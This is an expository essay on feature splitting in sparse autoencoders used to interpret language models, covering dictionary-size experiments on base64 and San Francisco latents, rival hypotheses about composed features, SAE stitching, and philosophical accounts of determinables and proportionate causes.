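# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and the choice of explanatory grain

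## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and determinable properties

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use SAEs to find out which properties of a text a language model represents. They have to choose the number of entries in advance, and their choice affects what they find. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on one small language model. The smallest, with 512 entries, had a single entry for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The SAE with 4,096 entries had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 strings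 that encode readable text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles dividing red into shades such as scarlet and crimson, and philosophers have a worked-out account of how red relates to scarlet. It is an open question whether that account fits the split entries, and whether an explanation of the model's behaviour should cite the one broad entry or the three narrow ones.

### Activations and directions

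A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations at that layer. Interpreting them one at a time, by looking for the text that makes a given number large, works badly. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, a single neuron (one coordinate of the vector) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

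The alternative is to look for directions. Suppose that an activation vector x is roughly a sum of arrows, one for each property that the token or its context has, and that the length of each arrow reflects how strongly the property is present:

x ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + ρ₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction for the first property and ρ₁ is its strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents this as the linear representation hypothesis. To read off a property, one takes the dot product of x with the property's direction, which measures how far x extends in that direction. If all the directions are at right angles to one another, the other properties do not affect the reading.

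An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, and a model of ordinary text plausibly has more than n properties to track. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that small networks do this on synthetic data when the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. This overlap causes interference, where a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of the signal from overlapping features.

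Shi and colleagues give an example in which three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each represent a property. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first property is present, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes the two false readings, so two dimensions are enough to recover any one of the three properties exactly. If all three are present in equal strength, though, the vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish this case from the one where all three are absent. The arrangement therefore depends on properties seldom occurring together. Many properties of text are rare enough for this. Arabic script, for instance, made up 0.13% of the tokens that Bricken and colleagues used.

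### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions and the strengths when all one has is the activations. It has two halves, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in a form that comes to this when the activation function is a ReLU:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns the n numbers of x into a list f of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. Each of the m entries is a latent, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. One row of the matrix W_enc and one number from b_enc determine when a given latent is active. The second line is the decoder, which builds the reconstruction x̂. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, called its decoder direction. An active latent adds this vector, scaled by its activation,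 to the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the matrices and the constants over a large stock of activations, eight billion of them in the case of Bricken and colleagues, so as to make the following loss small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the second term, an SAE could reconstruct x well by using most of its latents at once, and the result would be no easier to read than x itself. Ideally the penalty would apply to the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and gives training no usable gradient, so the sum is used instead. Penalising the sum is known to push activations below their proper size. An SAE could also lower this penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the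 activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match, so Bricken and colleagues held every decoder direction to length one. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token.

The dictionary size, or width, of an SAE is m, its number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same sparsity penalty. Between the narrowest and the widest, L0 rose only from 35 to 44, while the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. Dividing width by L0 shows that the average latent fires on about one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and about one in 2,200 in the largest. Some of the rarer latents in a wide dictionary may be slices of broader latents from a smaller one,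 while others may cover something that the smaller dictionary missed altogether.

The loss gives a reason to expect slicing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose letters in base64 text produce an activation with two perpendicular parts, one of length 4 that all base64 text shares and one of length 3 specific to letters. Digits produce the same shared part, with the second part reversed. A single base64 latent that points along the shared part misses the second part, giving a squared error of 9 and a penalty of 4λ. Adding one corrective latent for letters and another for digits removes the error and brings the penalty on each token to 4λ + 3λ = 7λ. If letters and digits instead get one latent each, pointing along their whole activation, which by Pythagoras has length 5, the error is again zero and the penalty is 5λ. For small λ this last arrangement has the lowest loss (ignoring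 the slight shrinkage mentioned above). It contains no latent for base64 as such, although the shared part is still there in the model's activations.

A large dictionary has enough latents for the arrangement with the lowest training loss, but a small one may not. More generally, dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, a theoretical paper from 2026. If so, a split is by itself poor evidence that the network lacks the broader property.

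### Latents, features and two ways of testing them

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. Bricken and colleagues use it both for the entries of the dictionary and for whatever the model itself represents, and the phrase "feature splitting" keeps this ambiguity. It helps to use separate terms. A latent is an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a feature is a property that the model represents or uses. A latent may or may not capture a feature. Leask and colleagues make much the same distinction in their glossary, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the decoder's columns only as "candidate feature directions".

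The caution has some basis. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined closely seems to stand for Arabic script, which accounts for 81% of the tokens on which it fires. Yet in a random sample of text it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The prefix is still Arabic, and the first latent's failure to fire is no reason to think the model represents it as something else. The latent just does not cover exactly the cases that have the property. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report in their survey that on several standard evaluations, SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones. Making sense to a human reader is therefore not enough to make a latent a feature of the model.

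So splitting happens first of all to latents. Learning about the model requires other tools, two of which matter most here.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a property named in advance. For base64, the researcher labels tokens as base64 or not, then looks for a direction whose dot product with the activation vector x is above some threshold for base64 tokens and below it for the others. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information in an easily readable form. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from "some decoder can get information about this" up to an account that predicts the network's behaviour in cases it was not fitted to. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a nonlinear decoder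 may still recover it. If two rare features share a single dimension as opposites, one positive and one negative, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear reading accounts for only half the variance of either. Probes are also limited on questions of grain, meaning how specific a feature or description is, because the researcher sets the grain by choosing the labels. A probe for base64 text and a probe for base64 digits could both succeed on the same model without showing which property the model uses.

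Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a latent. The researcher sets the latent's activation to zero and looks at what changes in the model's output. Bricken and colleagues ran a text through the model as far as the layer in question, subtracted the contribution of the Arabic-script latent, and let the rest of the model run. In one short example, the model became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability work for AI safety, presents ablation as the test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. If it is, the behaviour should disappear when the component is removed. An SAE of this kind is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so a sensible effect on the output is an independent check.

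### Determinables and determinates

In *Logic, Part I* (1921), Johnson proposed calling terms like colour and shape *determinables* in relation to terms like red and circular, which he called *determinates*. The labels are relative, so red is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Determinables and Determinates*).

Johnson wanted new words because a description can become more specific in two different ways. It can gain another adjective, as when "red" becomes "red and round", or an adjective it already has can become more definite, as when "red" becomes "scarlet". Only the second is determination, because scarlet is a way of being red rather than redness plus a separate property.

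In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the relation a modal form, that is, one in terms of what must and what could be the case. A property P determines a property Q only if

(i) necessarily, whatever has P has Q, and

(ii) possibly, something has Q and lacks P.

Whatever is scarlet must be red, and something could be red without being scarlet, so scarlet and red meet the condition. The condition is stated with "only if" because, as Yablo admitted, it is necessary but not sufficient. Conjunctive properties also meet it. Whatever is red and round must be red, and something could be red and square, but being red and round is not a specific way of being red, because roundness is a matter of shape, not colour. Philosophers have therefore looked for further marks of determination, such as the fact that nothing can be both red and blue all over at once.

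This gap makes it harder to read splitting as determination. A token that is a digit in base64 text must be in base64 text, but a token can be in base64 text without being a digit, so the modal condition is satisfied. However, "a digit in base64 text" seems to mean "in base64 text, and a digit", which is specific in Johnson's first way rather than his second.

The SAE literature has its own terms for the relation. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats hierarchy as set inclusion, where a concept is more specific than another if its instances form a subset of the other's. Feature splitting then means that several narrow units with little overlap together cover roughly what one broad unit covered. This is close to Yablo's condition but not the same. Yablo's condition concerns every possible case, whereas a researcher who checks inclusion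 by running text through a model tests only the sampled text. One latent could therefore nest inside another in the sample merely because the sample lacked counterexamples. The definition of splitting is also approximate, as it has to be with real data, while Yablo's "necessarily" allows no exceptions.

Latents also can't be determinates of one another, because determination holds between properties and a latent is a component of the autoencoder with an activation threshold. If anything here is a determinate, it must be the property that a narrow latent detects, with the property that the broad latent detects as its determinable. The case of "al-" shows that identifying either property takes some work.

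### Proportionate causes

Yablo was interested in determination largely because of a puzzle about causes. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet patch and she pecks. The puzzle is whether she pecked because the patch was red or because it was scarlet. An online essay, *Proportionality*, reports a weaker and a stronger version of Yablo's answer. On the weaker version, it is better to cite the redness. On the stronger one, it is true that the red colour caused the peck and false that the scarlet colour did. The problem with citing the scarlet colour is that it wrongly suggests Sophie would not have pecked at a crimson patch.

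In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, the philosopher Neil McDonnell adds a second pigeon, Alice, who pecks at all and only scarlet things. Alice also pecks at the scarlet patch, but "because it was red" is the wrong explanation for her peck, since she would have ignored a crimson patch, which is also red. "Because it was coloured" is too unspecific for either pigeon.

A cause is *proportionate* to its effect when it is specific enough to account for the effect and no more specific than that. *Fifty Shades of Red. Proportionality, Causality, and Philosophy of Life* quotes James Woodward's 2021 definition, which says that a causal claim should capture all the ways in which the effect depends on the cause "without falsely implying dependency relations that do not hold". Christian List and Peter Menzies give two conditions that can be used to test for this. In the relevant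 nearby situations, the effect should be present if the cause is present, and absent if the cause is absent. For Sophie, red meets both conditions, but scarlet fails the second because a crimson patch might have taken its place with the same effect. For Alice, red fails the first. The patch is the same in both cases, so the right grain depends on what the bird's behaviour is sensitive to.

The proportionate cause also depends on exactly what one wants explained. Weslake's *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation* (2013) works with causal claims of the form "C rather than C′ caused E rather than E′". Such a claim holds if E′ would have happened had C′ happened instead. The patch being scarlet rather than green caused Sophie to peck rather than not peck. Its being scarlet rather than crimson did not cause her to peck rather than not peck, but it did cause Alice to. An *explanandum*, then,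 is the thing to be explained together with the alternative one has in mind. If the alternative changes, the proportionate cause may change too, even for a single bird. If Sophie pecks at every red patch but pecks hard only at scarlet ones, redness explains why she pecked rather than sat still, and scarletness explains why she pecked hard rather than softly. Similarly, asking why a language model continued a string with more base64 rather than with English is different from asking why it chose a letter rather than a digit.

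Philosophers disagree about whether proportionality is a condition on causation or on explanation. List and Menzies build it into causation, so on their view scarlet does not cause Sophie's pecking. McDonnell regards that as a defect of such theories. Weslake suggests that proportionality may belong to the theory of explanation instead. On this view, the overly specific claim is true, but asserting it is misleading because a more explanatory claim was available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yablo himself thought it a truism that determinates do not compete with their determinables for causal influence. A choice between latents needs only the weaker, explanatory version of proportionality. We can accept that the narrow latents are causes and still ask whether citing them gives the better explanation.

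A harder problem is what Weslake calls cheap sufficiency. For any effect, all the events that would have been enough to produce it can be joined with "or". The resulting disjunction is less specific than any event on the list and still sufficient, so a rule that favours the least specific sufficient cause will always pick it. If Sophie also pecks at the sound of a bell, the rule selects "a red patch or a bell" over "a red patch". Weslake surveys several repairs, including a demand that causes be reasonably natural, and does not choose between them. Whichever repair is adopted, proportionality can only choose among candidates that have already passed some other test. Red is such a candidate because its shades belong together in a way that red patches and bells do not.

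Applying this to SAEs assumes that the property behind the single base64 latent is related to the properties behind its three successors as red is to scarlet and crimson. This hypothesis needs testing, and Johnson and Yablo don't provide evidence for it, since they wrote about properties such as colours and mental states. It could fail because the narrow latents detect conjunctions. The broad property might also remain in the model even though no latent in a large dictionary tracks it, or the behaviour in question might depend on a grain that neither dictionary supplies.

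## The view that larger dictionaries approach the model's true features

One answer to the question of grain is that the model has a definite set of features, and that a large enough dictionary would list them. Bricken and colleagues proposed this in 2023, in the paper that named feature splitting. They conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited latents would return an idealised set of "true features", which often come in clusters of similar ones. A small dictionary has fewer latents, so each one stands in for several true features and is less specific than any of them. If so, the single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary summarises finer features that the model had all along. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's short account of this work for general readers, describes the number of latents as a "knob" that sets the resolution at which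 one sees the model.

### Splitting in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained a series of SAEs, with the same sparsity penalty and increasing width, on the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They chose such a small model partly because it probably has fewer true features than a large one, so a dictionary of practical size might cover them all. One base64 latent in the dictionary of 512 latents became three in the dictionary of 4,096, and the dictionary of 16,384 had "many more".

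The base64 latent in the smallest dictionary seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. Its three successors in a larger dictionary together cover about the same tokens. The letter latent and the digit latent make mostly the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less. This difference arises because the tokenizer combines adjacent digits into one token, so an 8 followed by a 9 would have appeared as the single token 89. A single-digit token is therefore evidence that the next token is not a digit.

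The third latent fires on base64 that encodes readable text, but this pattern wasn't obvious at first. The researchers got a clue from its strong response to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the text on which each of the three latents fired most strongly. Only the third latent's examples contained stretches that decoded to ASCII (plain letters, digits and punctuation).

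This is good evidence for the conjecture. The SAE wasn't trained to separate digits from letters and had no access to the model's predictions, yet the separation matches a real difference in those predictions. The letter latent also has a close counterpart in a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, with a correlation of 0.85 between their activations. Across the 4,096-latent dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the second model was 0.72. These correlations make it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run, but they don't rule out a systematic artefact, because two SAEs with the same loss could make the same unnecessary splits.

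The geometry of the latents is also consistent with this view. Bricken and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from all three dictionaries and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The base64 latents formed one cluster and the Arabic-script latents another, among many more. Their explanation is that similar features have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in two different kinds of text should both promote a space followed by a capital letter, so it makes sense for the model to represent them with similar directions.

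To trace which latents in a large dictionary descend from which in a small one, the researchers compared activations rather than directions. Plain cosine similarity works badly for this. It is 1 when two latents' activations are proportional and 0 when they never fire together. Suppose a broad latent fires on 100 tokens and a narrow one fires on 10 of those, both always with strength 1. Their cosine similarity is 10/(√100 × √10), or about 0.32, although the narrow latent fires only where the broad one does. The *masked* cosine similarity is the higher of two values, one computed only on the tokens where the first latent fires and the other only on the tokens where the second fires. On the narrow latent's 10 tokens, both activations are always 1, so the masked value is 1.

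They linked two latents when this value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of the richness of splitting. This threshold is lenient. If the broad latent fired on only two of the narrow latent's ten tokens, the masked value would be √0.2, or about 0.45, and the pair would still be linked.

The graph they published starts from three latents for technical writing in the 512-latent dictionary. The larger dictionaries distinguish "the" from "a", and then "the" in one subject from "the" in another, and the next-token predictions differ accordingly. But the links don't form a tree, because latents at one size both split and merge to form the latents at the next. Some of the extra links may only reflect the lenient threshold, but the researchers describe a more general pattern that would produce merging anyway. Small dictionaries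 tend to have latents for a token in any context, or for a context with any token, while larger ones have latents for a specific token in a specific context. A latent for "the" in topology can thus come from both a latent for "the" and a latent for mathematics. This is compatible with the conjecture, since two coarse summaries of the same fine features may overlap.

### Two apparent bugs and the number of features

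Bricken and colleagues also used the conjecture to explain two things that had looked like faults in their SAEs.

In small dictionaries, many latents fire on a single token, and apparently on every instance of it. One of these fires on the letter P at the start of a word. This would be an odd use of the layer under study, because the model could get the same effect more efficiently by adjusting its statistics for which token tends to follow which. According to the conjecture, the model has many features for P in different contexts, with different effects on the output, rather than one general feature, and a small dictionary can't separate them. The researchers did find P latents for different contexts in larger dictionaries, but they found them by hand and not with the masked cosine.

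The opposite oddity was a dictionary with several latents for what seemed to be one context, such as the three for base64. The conjecture implies that such latents look redundant only until someone works out what distinguishes them, as happened with base64.

If the conjecture is right, it matters less whether a researcher has found the "correct number of features", because a dictionary that is too small still gives a true but coarser picture of the same features. A researcher could survey a large model with a small dictionary and switch to a larger one for the details, as happened with base64. The finest grain that the model has would still be the most accurate, and coarser descriptions would be conveniences. But it doesn't follow that the finest grain gives the best explanations. Sophie the pigeon may well see the difference between scarlet and crimson, but "because it was red" is still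 the better explanation of her peck.

### Larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

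Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. So the number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the number of live latents. That growth shows no sign of levelling off, though one example can't establish a trend.

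Some of the additions did not come from splitting. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues looked more systematically at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's chance of having its own latent rises with how often it occurs in the training text. The chance passes 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They inferred that the model has many more features than they had extracted, as one would expect if the dictionary is a partial copy of a very long list.

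They also noted that a concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. If the model itself represents the city this way, a latent for New York City in a larger dictionary would be an artifact of the SAE rather than one of the model's own features.

### The rival hypothesis

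Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that splitting is mostly a wide SAE learning latents for common combinations of the model's broad features. In his account, these broad features, such as "the token is *the*" and "the text is mathematical prose", have nearly perpendicular directions. The SAE learns latents for their combinations because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty.

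The reward is the one in the earlier example with invented numbers, where a single latent along the sum of two perpendicular parts incurred a smaller penalty than a latent for each part. If both parts have length 1 and we again ignore shrinkage, the combination latent lowers the loss by 2λ − √2λ, or about 0.59λ, each time the two features occur together. Using that latent for a rare third feature that the dictionary lacks would instead lower the loss by 1 − λ each time that feature occurs. If λ is 0.1, the combination is the better use of the latent when it is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature. A wide dictionary could therefore fill up with variants of "the" and miss rare features.

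An SAE might also split a single broad feature into pieces that correspond to nothing else in the model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports something like this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Features that were either present or absent split into many smaller ones "without clear interpretation". The base64 latents, by contrast, each followed an intelligible rule.

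The conjecture and Till's hypothesis both predict that wider dictionaries will have more latents, with narrower meanings and similar directions. If "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" are each the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, they share one part and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they will cluster even if the model has no such fine features. Till's hypothesis also explains merging more simply, because a combination naturally has one parent for each part. Shi and colleagues observe that a split may reflect structure in the model, or it may improve the SAE's loss without recovering any further features.

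The two views also differ in other predictions. If Till is right, the direction for "the in mathematics" should be roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematics, and the narrow latent should have no effect on the output beyond the joint effect of those two features. The conjecture implies that narrow features have effects of their own. It also implies that splitting will stop once every true feature has a latent, whereas Till would expect it to continue as long as common combinations remain to be added.

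As a further test, Till proposed penalising SAEs for having decoder directions that are close together. If the true features point in similar directions, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. If similar directions mostly come from combinations of features, it should do little harm and free latents for features that an ordinary SAE misses. One reader of Till's essay tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 active latents per token instead of 17. This slightly favours Till's view, but the reader called the experiment "quick and dirty" and didn't report whether the new latents matched broad features or rare ones. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) then showed that SAEs do learn combinations in small models built for the purpose. The incentive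 to learn combinations is therefore real, but we can't tell from toy models how much of the splitting in language models it accounts for.

Bricken and colleagues had already considered something close to Till's hypothesis. They had not expected to find hundreds of latents for "the", and they accepted that the sparsity penalty might be partly responsible, but they thought many of these fine features were probably real. Their reason was that each feature in a one-layer model adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible next token. If "the" and physics were separate features, their contributions would add up, so being in a physics text would raise the score of "electron" by the same amount after "the" as after any other word. To predict more sharply than this sum allows, the model has to have a feature for "the in physics" itself.

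This is the best argument for fine features because it is based on what the model has to do rather than on what an SAE finds. It is weaker for deeper models, where later layers could compute the combination from two separate features. It also applies only to combinations for which a simple sum would predict badly. The base64 digits may well be one of these, but the argument gives no reason to think every split is.

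### What an unlimited dictionary would return

The word "unlimited" creates a more basic problem for the conjecture. The decoder directions all have length one, so the active latents' activations must sum to at least the length of the vector they produce (leaving aside the constant b_dec). The two are equal only if every active latent points the same way. For a given reconstruction, the penalty is therefore lowest when only one latent is active. With no limit on width, the loss favours a separate latent for every direction in which an activation ever points. A commenter on Till's essay made the same point and added that such a dictionary would have discarded all the structure in the data. Till replied that a one-layer encoder couldn't always keep neighbouring latents from firing too. That limits the splitting but gives no reason for it to stop at the model's true features.

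The conjecture is more plausible if it is limited to the claim that, over a wide range of sizes, the dictionary matches the true features and extra latents go unused. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests for such a plateau, and compares the worry that there is none to measuring a coastline, which gets longer without limit as the ruler gets shorter. The test used small networks with 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a weak penalty it kept growing, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. So a plateau can exist, but finding it depends on the sparsity penalty, which the researcher also has to choose.

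Whether language models have such a plateau depends on what their features are like. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as having N latents to divide among features. If every feature is simply on or off, each needs only one latent, and the best allocation covers the N most common features. Larger dictionaries then add features in order of frequency, much as Templeton and colleagues observed.

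Some features may instead be *manifolds*, which take a continuous range of values, like the points of a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a circle with more and more latents, each for a shorter arc. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. Michaud and colleagues show that if β is smaller than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary 10,000 times larger would represent only 1,000 times as many features. In one of their simulations, where one very common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. They don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding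 arcs early.

Bricken and colleagues had themselves raised the possibility of manifolds, which they suggested might explain why splitting continued. They conceded that in this case the question of the correct number of features "may not be well-posed". The following year, Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet had, and wondered whether getting all of them was the right way to frame the goal.

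Leask and colleagues have since used two techniques, SAE stitching and meta-SAEs, to argue that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of atomic features. Even when such a list exists, an SAE may not recover it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treat splitting as a defect and offer a method meant to avoid it. The method divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. On each input it marks some parts as necessary, and removing any combination of the others must preserve the model's output. This discourages cutting one mechanism into many slices and marking only one as necessary, because tests that left some of the other slices on would add their contributions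 and spoil the output.

They applied it to a four-layer language model and compared the result with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Between dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Their method used 6,500 to 7,000 parts regardless of how many were available. After an eightfold increase in size, 57.0% of units in one type of transcoder had more than one close match, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions, compared with 2.7% for their method.

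These matches confirm that transcoder latents split, but not that the splits are spurious. A latent for "the" would closely match both a genuine fine feature near it and a mere combination of "the" with a topic. The conjecture also predicts the growth in live latents if the model has more than 32,000 true features. The stable count is more informative because it suggests that the training objective creates the pressure to split and that a different objective can remove it. Yet the parts themselves are not very stable. Across runs with different random starts, the average similarity between a part and its best match was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore doubt that there is one correct decomposition. They think it quite possible that a network has a space of equally good ones, and that the same is true of dictionary learning.

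## The view that no dictionary size is canonical

Bushnaq and colleagues treated splitting as a defect and tried to avoid it by dividing up a model's weights instead of its activations. Leask and colleagues kept the ordinary SAE and examined its latents at different dictionary sizes. They conclude that no size gives a *canonical* set of units, which would have to be unique, with no rival versions; complete, with no feature missing that an explanation of the model needs; and atomic, with members that don't divide into smaller ones. They read Bricken and colleagues' conjecture as the claim that a large enough dictionary would meet all three conditions. Their evidence indicates that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not atomic. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

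### Stitching two dictionaries together

The evidence on completeness comes mainly from the eight GPT-2 Small SAEs described earlier, each with twice as many latents as the one before. For the last column of this table, Leask and colleagues set the layer's activations to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They then replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the decline this reversed.

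| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Damage repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The first doubling cuts the error by 18% and the last by 6%, so the gains shrink but don't stop. A wider dictionary could do better because it describes the same things more finely or because it describes more things, and these figures are consistent with both explanations. Leask and colleagues devised *SAE stitching* to distinguish between them.

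Because a reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' contributions, a researcher can take a single latent from a larger SAE, together with its rule for firing, and add its contribution to the output of a smaller SAE trained on the same layer. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably already supplied what the latent adds, and the sum now counts it twice. If both SAEs have a base64 latent that contributes the same vector of length 4, for example, the combined reconstruction contains a vector of length 8 instead of 4.

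There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues compared each latent in the larger SAE with the smaller SAE by finding the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent *novel* if this maximum was below 0.7 and a *reconstruction latent* if it was above. They chose 0.7 because that is roughly where adding a latent switches from helping to hurting. For a pair of SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, they used 0.4 because the switch came at about that value.

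Novel latents can be added to the smaller SAE, but reconstruction latents have to replace existing ones. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two SAEs when their similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a block. For example, three narrower latents might replace one broad one. Adding novel latents raises L0, and the swaps lower it again because the larger dictionary needs fewer active latents to describe the same content. By repeating the two steps, they moved fairly smoothly from 768 latents to 12,288. Both steps lowered the error on average, although individual swaps tended to raise it.

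One of the novel latents in the SAE with 1,536 entries fires on the phrase "make sure". The SAE with 768 entries has no entry for this phrase, and its nearest directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the novel latent. On text where the latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher.

The number of novel latents depends on the pair of SAEs. For this pair, Leask and colleagues count 657 of the 1,536 latents as novel, or 43%. In a preliminary version, they had put the share at about 35% for larger SAEs in general, without saying which pairs the figure came from. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap in error between the two dictionaries in the table.

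Widening a dictionary therefore makes finer divisions among the concepts a smaller one already covered, and it also adds concepts the smaller one missed. Anthropic's comparison of dictionary size to a knob for resolution fits only the first effect. A researcher who chooses a small dictionary for its broad latents also loses concepts that only the larger one captures, such as "make sure".

The division between novel and reconstruction latents is not sharp. Shi and colleagues point out that it puts a threshold on a similarity that varies continuously. In the preliminary version's counts for this pair of dictionaries, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered the error when added individually, so that label is reliable. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, which supposedly repeat the smaller dictionary, 598 raised the error, but 281, nearly a third, lowered it.

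So far, stitching doesn't count against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues either. They expected small dictionaries to miss features. The SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents are both incomplete, as we would expect if larger dictionaries were approaching a complete list. However, some reconstruction latents closely match several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for blue squares would match one for blue and one for squares. If these reconstruction latents are compounds, the larger dictionary is not getting nearer to the smallest units, which is a problem for the conjecture.

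### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a wide dictionary are compounds by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. This *meta-SAE* approximates each direction using a few entries of its own, called meta-latents. They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents to the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions, whereas so few meta-latents would explain little if the directions had no parts in common.

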